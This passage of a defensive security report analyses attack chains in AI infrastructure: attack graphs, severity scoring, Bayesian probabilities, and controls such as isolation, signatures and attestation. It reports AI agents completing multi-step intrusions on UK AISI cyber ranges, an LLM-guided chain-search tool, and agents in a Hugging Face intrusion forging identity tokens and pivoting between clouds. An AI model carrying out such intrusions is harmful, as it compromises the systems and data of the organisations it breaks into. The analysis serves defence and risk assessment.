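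The usual choice is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the fix that blocks the most remaining paths. Suppose there are six paths. Fix A blocks paths 1, 2 and 3, fix B blocks 4, 5 and 6, and fix C blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy algorithm picks C first because it blocks four paths. It must then add both A and B to block paths 3 and 6. That makes three fixes, although A and B alone would have been enough.

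There is a limit to how badly this can go. If no fix blocks more than d paths, the greedy set is at most

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

times the size of the smallest set. For d = 4 the limit is about 2.1, and for d = 1,000 it is about 7.5. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, also use textbook approximations of this kind. Counting the paths can itself be slow, but Jha and colleagues show that it takes time proportional to the graph's size if the graph has no loops and no path uses the same attack step twice.

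The smallest set of fixes may not take the least effort. Introducing signatures could take months, while the build team could pin its package the same day. A defender can estimate the effort for each fix and minimize the total, which is at least as hard to compute as the smallest set. In the example, a sensible order would be to pin the package and patch the serving software first, then introduce signature checks so that the next flaw in either place doesn't reopen a path.

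### What each team has to supply

MulVAL gets software versions and settings from a scanner on each machine, and it uses a firewall management tool to find which connections the network allows. Administrators enter by hand who owns each account and where the important data is. A model that covers several clouds and layers needs the same kinds of information from more people.

| Kind of fact | Example | Who usually has it |
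|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | A6000 card with ECC switched off | Operator of the machine |
| Reachability | Serving pods can connect to the registry | Network or platform team |
| Identity | A health-reporting credential can start evaluation jobs | Owner of the cloud account |
| Guarantee | The registry accepts uploads only from accounts with write permission | Team that runs the component |
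| Assumption | Training expects every registry model to have passed evaluation | Team that uses the component |

Identities take the most work to model because each system has its own names for them. A serving program may appear as a service account in Kubernetes, a role in AWS and a user in the registry. Unless the graph shows that the service account can obtain the role, and that the role can log in as the registry user, it will contain three short paths that seem to be dead ends.

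The wording of facts also matters. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), logical attack graphs cannot properly trace causes when a rule contains a negation, although an extension to MulVAL addresses this. Modellers can avoid negation by writing "the training cluster accepts unsigned models" instead of "the training cluster does not check signatures". But if the training team then supplies no information, F8 is missing from the model and the tool reports that the next model is safe. It is more cautious to assume a check is absent until a team confirms it exists.

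### When a guarantee falls short of an assumption

A list of known vulnerabilities would not have produced R4, because nothing in the registry or the training cluster is broken. A defender can find edges like this by comparing what one component guarantees with what another assumes about it. Software engineers use a formal version of this, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to verify large programs in parts.

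Let G be the set of properties that a supplying component guarantees, and A the set of properties that the receiving component relies on. A property in A that does not follow from G is a gap. A gap becomes an edge in the graph if an attacker can make the property false. The edge's precondition is the access needed to do that, and its postcondition is whatever the receiving component then lets the attacker do.

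In the example, the registry lets only accounts with write permission upload a model. The training cluster treats every model in the registry as approved by the company's engineers, but an intruder using a permitted account could have uploaded one. The precondition for this step is therefore write access to the registry, and the postcondition is control over the starting point of the next model.

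Several earlier cases have the same structure:

| What the supplier guaranteed | What the receiver assumed | Resulting edge |
|---|---|---|
| The IOMMU lets the GPU write only to permitted memory | The GPU driver treats data in that memory as valid | Control of GPU memory → root on the host |
| SAP's checks stop customers from running a pod as root | The network rules treat the proxy's user identity as proof that traffic comes from the proxy | Permission to start a pod → internal network |
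| Hugging Face's loader checks web addresses against an approved list | The worker treats whatever the loader returns as part of the dataset | Permission to upload a dataset → the worker's own files |
| A cloud provider wipes a server's disks between customers | The next customer treats the whole server as clean | Root on a rented server → altered firmware under the next customer |

In each row, the team responsible for the guarantee could test its component thoroughly and find that it works. The gap appears only when someone compares the two statements. A practical way to do this is to ask the receiving team what must be true of its inputs for its component to be safe, then ask the supplying team whether it guarantees that.

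All four rows rely on hindsight. Teams rarely write down assumptions that seem obvious, such as that a dataset contains only data, and a complete list for even one component would be very long. The comparison is most manageable at trust boundaries, where there are fewer components to consider and different companies or teams are most likely to have different ideas of what is safe.

### Tools for clusters, identities and AI systems

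Existing tools automate parts of this work. BloodHound maps how an attacker could move between accounts in Microsoft's identity systems. Datadog's open-source KubeHound computes attack paths in Kubernetes clusters. Their main advantage over a hand-built model is that they collect most of the facts automatically. In the registry example, such a tool could show how an intruder in a serving container reaches the cluster's credentials. Someone would still have to add what the registry credential permits and how a training job in another cloud treats the files.

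*ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL to applications built from AI agents. The main reason for choosing MulVAL was that users can write their own rules, and the paper also cites a comparison of seven tools that found MulVAL the most extendable and scalable. This suggests that the algorithms from 2005 and 2006 are still adequate, and that modelling AI systems mainly requires new rules and better facts.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), by Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, starts from published attacks instead of one company's configuration. The team collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They also gathered vulnerability data from more than 800 software repositories. For each major vulnerability, they recorded the phase of a model's life in which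 it first appears, the software layer it abuses and the infrastructure it finally exposes. Poisoning a model registry, for example, first appears in deployment, abuses the serving layer and exposes the Kubernetes control plane. Two security professionals checked the labels and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A neural network learns to estimate severity from a graph that includes these labels. The framework can help a defender decide which kinds of cross-layer edge to look for, but it cannot show whether a particular training cluster accepts unsigned models, because no public database contains that information. An engineer can also check a MulVAL path one step at a time, but cannot check a severity score that way.

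*Cascade*, a 2026 framework from Banerjee and colleagues, searches for chains in a specific system. Its corpus covers 100 research papers on attacks against models' algorithms, 100 CVEs in AI frameworks, packages and libraries, and an unspecified number of hardware attacks. The team sorted the attacks and vulnerabilities by the property they violate (confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability or authorization) and by the type of attacker they require (remote, privileged or hardware).

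A user gives *Cascade* a description of the system, an attacker's goal and the attacker's capability. A language model then guides the search:

1. It composes an abstract sequence from types of vulnerability, such as one that alters a database followed by one that makes use of the altered entries.
2. It chooses specific attacks that fit the system's components. If one fails in testing, it uses the result to choose another.
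3. It tests complete chains in the deployed system, compares their feasibility and success rates, and continues until one works or time runs out.

The search can also include steps that raise the attacker from one level to another, so it resembles matching preconditions and postconditions. However, a language model makes the selection without a fixed set of rules.

MulVAL finds every attack path that its facts and rules allow, but does not test whether the steps work in practice. *Cascade* tests its chains, but a chain may still exist if its search runs out of time, and its 100 CVEs are a very small sample of the flaws in a typical AI stack. A defender could use an attack graph to find candidate paths, then test the most worrying ones on an isolated copy of the system.

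### How well a graph predicts real attacks

In the best direct test of MulVAL, the tool did worse than random guessing at predicting which machines attackers could compromise. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, gave it scanner results and network layouts for 199 machines in eight fictitious organizations. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the networks for two days. They compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise.

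The teams may have left some vulnerable machines alone for lack of time, which would explain part of the second result. But a successful attack on a supposedly safe machine is a clear error. Simulated employees also opened every attachment and clicked every link, which made attacks easier than in most companies. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame inaccurate scanner results and the way MulVAL interpreted vulnerability information. They cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. The test involved ordinary office networks, but scanner results could easily be worse for AI systems, since mainstream scanners recognize few AI components.

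Defenders can partly allow for unknown flaws through hypothetical analysis, which Ou and colleagues included in MulVAL. The analyst adds an imaginary flaw to a component and checks what an attacker could do next. Before July 2026, Hugging Face did not know about its two loader flaws, but an analyst could have added the fact "the attacker runs code in a dataset worker" without knowing how the attacker got in. With accurate information about permissions, the graph would have shown a path from the worker to the overpowered connector.

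The number of combinations limits this method. Trying one imaginary flaw in each of the 48 projects in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack takes 48 runs, and trying every pair takes 1,128. The stack's 11,508 transitive packages form about 66 million pairs. An analyst can reduce the number of runs by grouping packages that run with the same permissions, since a flaw in any of them would give an attacker roughly the same access.

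Outdated facts make an attack graph inaccurate. If the model still lists a flaw that a team has fixed, defenders waste time on it. If an engineer widens a credential's permissions during an outage and nobody updates the model, the graph leaves out a real attack path. The MulVAL extension in *Graph models for Cybersecurity* can update a graph incrementally, so frequent updates take less computation, but it still has to be given the new facts. Control-plane logs record permission changes, so a company can use them to trigger updates. The company can also give each fact an expiry date and, if the fact's owner doesn't renew it, assume whatever would most help an attacker.

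Edges inside a cloud provider are harder to model because customers cannot see the facts at all. They can still assume first that all the provider's boundaries hold, and then that each one fails in turn. In the registry example, if another tenant in cloud A breaks into the serving machines, the attacker gains a new way into the serving cluster, but the path still passes through R4, so signature checks would stop it. If a tenant in cloud B breaks into the training machines, however, the attacker can alter the model after the cluster has checked its signature. The company should therefore question the provider of cloud B most closely about isolation.

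## How likely a chain is to succeed, and what severity scores leave out

An attack graph shows a path that almost anyone could follow in the same way as one that would take an expert months. No company can fix everything at once, so defenders also need to know which paths are likely to work. They usually have severity scores for single vulnerabilities, but these can rank the steps of a chain in the wrong order.

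### Scores, predictions and lists of exploited flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), managed by the US-based non-profit FIRST, rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, version 4.0 combines these Base metrics with defaults that assume the highest severity for current threats and for the victim's environment. A company can replace the defaults with what it knows about its own systems.

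A Base score is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how bad one flaw would be, but people often misuse it as an estimate of how likely an attack is. In a guide to CVSS, the researcher anpa1200 says almost every security team sorts its list by score and works down from 9.8. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates CVSS version 3 scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. If a vendor withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst case.

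The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. The estimate covers the whole internet, so a flaw can have a low EPSS score and still be easy to exploit at a company whose settings suit the attacker.

CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited and sets deadlines for US federal agencies to address them. *Worked Examples* (anpa1200) describes a flaw in Erlang/OTP, a programming platform, that CISA added on 9 June 2025 with a deadline of 30 June. An entry is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it can't warn the first victims because CISA adds it only after the flaw has been exploited.

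All three systems deal with one CVE at a time. In the registry example, only the flaw in the serving software would normally have a CVE number. The serving cluster's write permission, the build system's automatic installation of the newest package, and the training cluster's acceptance of unsigned models would have no score. The overprivileged connector at Hugging Face had no score either.

### How two medium flaws make a critical one

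Suppose a model gateway uses a web framework with a flaw that lets anyone on the network make a request appear to come from the gateway's own machine. On its own, the flaw lets an outsider change one unimportant setting. The gateway also has a maintenance command that an administrator working on that machine could misuse to take full control of it. The gateway's developers assumed that any request from the machine came from an administrator.

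Version 3.1 of CVSS scores a flaw whose damage stays within one component by adding two numbers, impact and exploitability, and rounding up to one decimal place. The impact is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low damage and 0.56 for high damage. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four factors, which are larger when the attack is easier.

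| Attack | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework flaw alone | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 | Medium |
| Maintenance command alone | 5.87 | 0.80 | 6.7 | Medium |
| Both in sequence | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |

The maintenance command has low exploitability because the attacker must already be a local administrator. The framework flaw removes that requirement, so the combined attack is as easy as exploiting the framework flaw and as damaging as the command.

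FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* and *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) both include a section on vulnerability chaining. An analyst may score a chain as one attack, combining the ease of exploiting its first flaw with the impact of its last, and list that score next to the individual ones. But this guidance is optional, and somebody has to notice the chain first. The framework's developers may not know the gateway exists. A scanner that looks up each CVE will report scores of 5.3 and 6.7, and a team that fixes only high and critical flaws will leave both open.

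Version 4.0 replaced the addition with expert rankings of groups of similar vulnerabilities, so the arithmetic above no longer applies exactly. Each score still covers a single vulnerability.

The Starlette and LiteLLM flaws are a real pair of this kind, except that the LiteLLM flaw's severity score was already high. Fixing the LiteLLM flaw first would have been the right choice, but a team that could not update LiteLLM immediately would have gained a lot from the Starlette fix, because an attacker would still have needed a key.

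### Probabilities for the registry example

A defender can estimate the probability that an attacker who has reached a given step will succeed at it within some period, such as a year. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. In this version of the serving path, the registry credential is on the host, so an intruder in the serving software must first escape from the container to get it.

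| Path | Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Run code in the serving container | 0.3 |
| Serving | Escape to the host | 0.5 |
| Serving | Use the host's credential to write to the registry | 0.8 |
| Package | Get a malicious package into the build system | 0.1 |
| Package | Use the build system's credential to write to the registry | 0.9 |
| Both | Tamper with the next model through the registry | 0.9 |

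If the steps are independent, the attacker reaches the registry through the serving cluster with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, and through the package with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that at least one path works is 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.09), or about 0.20. Multiplying this by the probability of the last step gives about 0.18 for the whole attack.

| Change | Chance of tampering |
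|---|---|
| No change | 0.18 |
| Container escape falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Malicious package falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Both of these | 0.02 |
| Last step falls from 0.9 to 0.05 | 0.01 |

Making the container escape ten times harder only halves the total risk, because the package path is unaffected. Even if the company closed the serving path completely, the risk would still be about 0.08. Every path goes through the last step, so reducing its probability from 0.9 to 0.05 removes 94% of the risk whatever the other probabilities are. A defender can therefore be confident about which fix is best without trusting the invented numbers for the earlier steps.

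This benefit depends on the new check working equally well on both paths. If the build system holds the signing key, an intruder there can sign the altered model, and the last step of the package path stays at 0.9. The total is then about 0.09 instead of 0.01, so keeping the key there loses nearly half of the benefit.

### Steps that share a cause

The assumption of independence is usually wrong, and for chains it is wrong in a dangerous direction. Suppose two steps each succeed with probability 0.9 when a company is behind with its patches and 0.1 when it is up to date, and that both states are equally likely. Each step then has an average probability of 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the correct figure is

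0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The error grows with the length of the chain. For five such steps, multiplying the averages gives about 0.03, while the true probability is about 0.30. A long chain that seems very unlikely to work by this calculation is fairly likely to work at a company that neglects patching.

The same correlation lowers the attacker's chance of success when the steps are alternatives. If only one of the two steps has to work, assuming independence gives a 0.75 probability of success, but the true probability is 0.59, because both attempts tend to fail at the same well-maintained companies. A defender who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the danger from long chains and overestimate the danger from having many short ones.

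Patching is only one possible common cause. A company that gives one service excessive permissions has probably done so elsewhere, and an attacker skilled enough for one difficult step is more likely to manage the next. The SemiAnalysis tests of GPU clouds hint that weaknesses cluster, since one provider failed all four version checks and Azure passed all four. Two providers are too few to establish a correlation, but the result is hard to reconcile with steps that fail independently.

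### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph can represent common causes. It is an attack graph in which each node has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its parents' states. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

In the patching example, the defender adds a node for "patching is behind" and makes it a parent of both steps. The steps then depend on each other only through that node and the order of the attack, and the calculation gives 0.41.

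The graph's main advantage over a single multiplication is that a defender can update it with evidence. If an audit finds that the patches are up to date, the estimated chance that the two-step chain succeeds falls from 0.41 to 0.01. If they are out of date, it rises to 0.81. Learning whether the patches are current is far more useful than refining the estimate for either step.

Alerts are evidence too. Suppose a sensor raises an alert 80% of the time when the attacker has completed the opening step, and 10% of the time when nothing has happened. By Bayes' theorem, an alert raises the probability of the whole chain to

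(0.41 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

Part of this increase comes from the alert being evidence of an intrusion, and part comes from the fact that a successful intrusion suggests the company patches poorly. A responder therefore has reason to worry about the next machine even if nothing has happened there yet.

In these graphs, a node with k parents can need a table with 2ᵏ rows, although simple "and" and "or" rules avoid most of them. An intruder can move from one machine to another and back, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops, so modellers have to remove them first. Exact calculation can become very slow in a large, densely connected graph.

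### Where the probabilities come from

Finding numbers to put in the tables is harder. CVSS exploitability scores can't be treated as probabilities, because a flaw that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 4. EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the wild within 30 days, rather than the probability that a given attempt will succeed. Red-team exercises measure whether attempts succeed, but few companies have run enough of them to estimate a rate.

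Researchers can also measure the success rate of each step separately and multiply the rates, as Banerjee and colleagues do in *Cascade* to estimate success rates of 57% to 77%. This gives a reasonable first estimate when nobody has run the complete attack many times. But each rate has to hold under the conditions the previous step leaves, and rates from different experiments may not. A rate measured on one laboratory's hardware might be much lower on another machine, or after an earlier step has disturbed the system.

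Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also treats any omitted step as certain to succeed. The *Cascade* estimate includes no rate for one required step. If that step worked half the time, the range would fall to 29–38%. The published figures are better read as the combined success rate of the measured steps under favourable conditions. To measure the whole chain, researchers would have to run it repeatedly from start to finish on one system and count every failure.

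### AI agents on long attack sequences

Researchers have now repeatedly tested attack chains end to end, though the attackers in these tests are language models and the targets are ordinary corporate networks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering.

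In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance.

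The results illustrate how sensitive a long chain's success is to the reliability of each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the success rate of the whole chain from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so the per-step figures are only averages, but they help explain why performance on a range can jump after a modest improvement in the model.

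AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Both did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but the results don't prove near-perfect reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

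| Test | Model | Completed the attack | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | $429 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range.

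Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and a Windows feature that protects credentials was off. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often a model would get in from outside.

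The absence of defenders may matter most. As an illustration, if each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of provoking a response that stopped it, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. But an alert helps stop an attack only if someone acts on it, and staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face missed or misread several alerts.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before. Larger budgets or human guidance might also improve the results. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some reason for caution about treating failure on a range as evidence of safety, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part, though an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

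The ranges are also a poor match for distributed AI infrastructure. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud accounts, so its results don't show how reliably a model would exchange one company's credential for another's. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did this, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also does not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

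### Cheaper attempts

The price of an attempt matters because an attacker can make many. If a chain works against 18% of similar companies, an attacker who tries it on ten of them has an 86% chance of at least one success, assuming independent outcomes. An expert who needs weeks for each company may not try ten, but an attacker using a program that costs a few hundred dollars a run can.

The cheapest models have so far made less progress. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 before stalling, and V4-Pro did worse, so none of these prices is for a complete chain.

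AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The forecast extrapolates from a few models, but the consequence would be serious because anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards, and no provider can cut off access.

Attackers already seem to be using such tools more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Better recognition of these attacks may explain some of the rise. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC says the weaknesses involved were not new, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is consistent with AI mainly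 increasing the number of attempts.

### How long the flaws stay open together

A chain of known flaws works only while all of them are unpatched. Suppose two programs each have six serious flaws a year, and attackers can use each flaw as soon as it becomes public. A team that updates once a month leaves each flaw unpatched for 15 days on average, so each program is exposed for about 90 days a year, or 25% of the time. If the exposed periods are independent, both programs are exposed at once about 6% of the time.

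If the team repairs each flaw within 12 hours, each program is exposed for about three days a year, and both are exposed at once only about 0.007% of the time. Patching 30 times faster makes the two-flaw chain available 900 times less often. The real gain would differ, partly because a monthly schedule leaves both programs most exposed on the same days, just before the update. Faster patching doesn't help with flaws that the developers don't yet know about, such as the one in OpenAI's package proxy.

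The NCSC now advises organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Most of the GPU clouds in the SemiAnalysis tests updated monthly or less often, and the example deadline in CISA's catalogue was three weeks. Very fast patching is also risky, because an untested driver update can stop a training run, and a pipeline that always installs the newest package would have fetched the malicious LiteLLM release. A company can reduce these risks by applying security fixes from a verified source immediately and letting other updates wait.

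## Controls that break chains

Besides patching individual flaws, defenders can block a whole kind of step in an attack chain, whichever flaw an attacker would use. For example, if the serving machines hold no credential for the model registry, an intruder who takes them over through an unknown flaw still can't write to the registry. Each such control adds expense or inconvenience, and each has a known way of failing.

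### Isolation

A container escape gives an attacker much less access if each customer's containers run inside a separate virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder who breaks out of a container gets root only on that virtual machine and still has to get past the hypervisor to reach other customers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, who escaped from containers at Replicate and DigitalOcean, conclude that containers should not be the only barrier. They recommend virtualization and safer container systems such as gVisor, although the toolkit flaw they exploited affected gVisor too.

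Virtual machines start more slowly than containers, use more memory, and are harder to share a GPU among. They also don't protect secrets that the operator puts inside them. If Replicate's database password had been in every customer's virtual machine, an intruder could have used it without attacking the hypervisor.

A company can rent whole servers instead of sharing them. This removes the other tenants, but the company pays for the servers even when they are idle. A previous customer may still have altered the firmware, and GPUBreach doesn't require a second tenant.

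Another kind of isolation separates the stages of a model's life. Serving machines take requests from strangers, evaluation machines run code that a model has just written, and training machines hold unreleased weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for Security Level 5, meaning protection that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. It puts every system that reads the most valuable weights into a Weight Enclave, a separate network inside one building. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write code interactively. Experiments that AI models write and run stay outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

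Researchers would lose the freedom to try an idea directly on the real model, and the company would lose some computing capacity. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators, and serving needs 90,000 of them by day but only 50,000 for eight hours at night. If the 40,000 spare chips are not allowed to switch to training, about 13% of its total daily capacity goes unused. Reinstalling all software and firmware before each switch would probably waste less capacity, but the reset has to cover every component, including the network cards.

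### Identity

Short-lived credentials remove the step in which an attacker finds an old key and uses it. A workload requests a token from an issuing service, which verifies the workload's identity and issues a token that works for a few minutes at one named service. In the AWS intrusion that Sysdig observed, the attacker found keys in public storage. If those keys had expired after 15 minutes, they would almost certainly have been useless by the time the attacker found them.

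Expiry is a weaker defence against an intruder who steals a fresh token. That attacker needed eight minutes to gain administrator access. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has at least eight minutes left 47% of the time. Expiry would therefore stop only about half of such attempts, and fewer against a faster attacker.

Binding the token to a workload helps more, because the receiving service also requires proof that the caller holds a private key that never leaves the workload. A copied token therefore fails on any other machine. But an intruder who stays inside the workload can still send requests and get new tokens from the issuer. Attackers can also target the issuer. At Hugging Face, the agents found a key for signing identity tokens and used it to make their own tokens, which no expiry rule could have prevented. If the issuer stops working, every workload that depends on it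 soon stops too.

If each cloud has its own token issuer, a token forged in one cloud won't work in the others. Orchestration software weakens this protection if it holds a powerful credential for every cloud. In a safer design, a small program in each cloud collects jobs from the central scheduler and applies local rules before running them. An intruder in the scheduler could then submit jobs but could not create an administrator account. However, the company has to maintain several sets of rules, and engineers will be tempted to make them all equally permissive.

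For the most sensitive actions, a company can require approval by two people. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this wherever an operation involves protected weights or their keys, with at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a decryption key K. It picks a random number K₁ of the same length and computes

K₂ = K ⊕ K₁,

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each approver holds one share. Neither share alone reveals anything about K, but K₁ ⊕ K₂ restores it. The weakness is the machine that combines the shares, because an intruder there can copy the whole key once both people have approved.

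People can't approve every read of the weights, since serving machines load them all day. Approval suits rarer events, such as letting a new workload read the weights or copying them to another cloud. In the earlier hypothetical, an engineer acting alone during an outage widened a credential's permissions. A second person might have asked why a health-reporting key needed to start jobs. But companies are most likely to bypass the approval rule during an outage. The NIST guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft warns about approval delays when safety requires an immediate response, and suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

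### Artifacts and signatures

Formats such as safetensors remove the step in which loading a model runs an attacker's code, but engineers have to convert older models and distribute any custom code separately. The program that reads the format can still contain a flaw, as the image decoder that vLLM used did.

Signatures let a loading program detect unauthorized changes to a model file. The signer computes a hash, h = H(model), a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs h with a private key. The loading program recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not who used the key or whether the file was safe.

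| What the attacker controls | Effect of checking signatures at loading |
|---|---|
| The registry's storage | The loader rejects an altered model |
| An upload credential without the signing key | The loader rejects an altered model |
| The training job, before signing | The company signs the attacker's model |
| The signing system | The attacker can sign any model |
| The machine that loads the model | The attacker can skip the check or alter the model afterwards |

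Signatures work best when the signing system is separate from the systems that make and store the files. For further protection, the build system can sign a record of which source code it used and which file it produced. The malicious LiteLLM packages had no matching code on GitHub, so customers who required such a record would have rejected them unless the attackers had also controlled the build system.

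Nobody can verify a model's weights by training it again, because retraining doesn't reproduce them exactly. Instead, the training and evaluation teams could sign the same hash of the weights from separate systems, and serving machines could require both signatures. This would also catch a model converted after evaluation. An attacker would have to compromise both signing systems, or alter the model before either team signed it without the evaluation revealing the change.

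A package's signature stays valid even after researchers find a serious flaw in the package, so the loader also needs a signed list of current versions. The list needs an expiry date so that an attacker can't supply an outdated one.

The check should cover the data that the program loads, because an attacker may be able to replace a file between the check and its use. Checking a large model is much faster if machines share the work. At 2 GB per second, one machine needs more than eight minutes to hash a terabyte, while 100 machines that hash 10 GB each need five seconds.

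Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject unsigned code, down to the small programs that perform single mathematical operations. Even then, a compromised host could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. They call this a composition attack, a vulnerability chain in which every step has a valid signature. To prevent this, firmware could accept only approved sequences, or developers could merge many operations into larger programs and verify those. According to their draft, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent such attacks, and merging operations may make the software more complex.

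### Evidence from CPUs and GPUs

Confidential computing breaks the link between controlling a host and reading the data in its workloads. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from accessing it. An intruder with root on the host can still shut down the virtual machine, but should not be able to read the model in it.

Attestation lets a remote party check a virtual machine with protected memory before sending it secrets. The processor measures the software that starts in the virtual machine and signs a report with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. A company can store its model encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report matches the expected values. A match proves that the expected software started, but not that it is free of flaws. An attacker who takes over an approved inference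 engine through a customer's request still gains access to the protected memory.

GPUs produce their own attestation reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes a chain of five certificates that lets a verifier confirm the GPU is genuine. The verifier then compares the firmware and driver measurements with the expected ones. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes separate procedures for CPU and GPU attestation, and the GPU's report includes a nonce, a fresh number from the verifier that prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

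Two genuine reports can still give a false picture if nothing connects them. Suppose an attacker obtains a valid CPU report from one machine and a valid GPU report from another, while the workload actually sends its data to a third device. A verifier that checks each report separately will accept both. One way to bind them is for the protected virtual machine to check the GPU itself, set up an encrypted connection to it and include the value

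r = H(N, G, C)

in the CPU's signed report. N is the nonce, G is the GPU's report and C identifies the encrypted connection. Substituting another GPU report changes r and exposes the swap. The verifier must also confirm that the software in the virtual machine performs these checks honestly, which it can do from the CPU's measurements.

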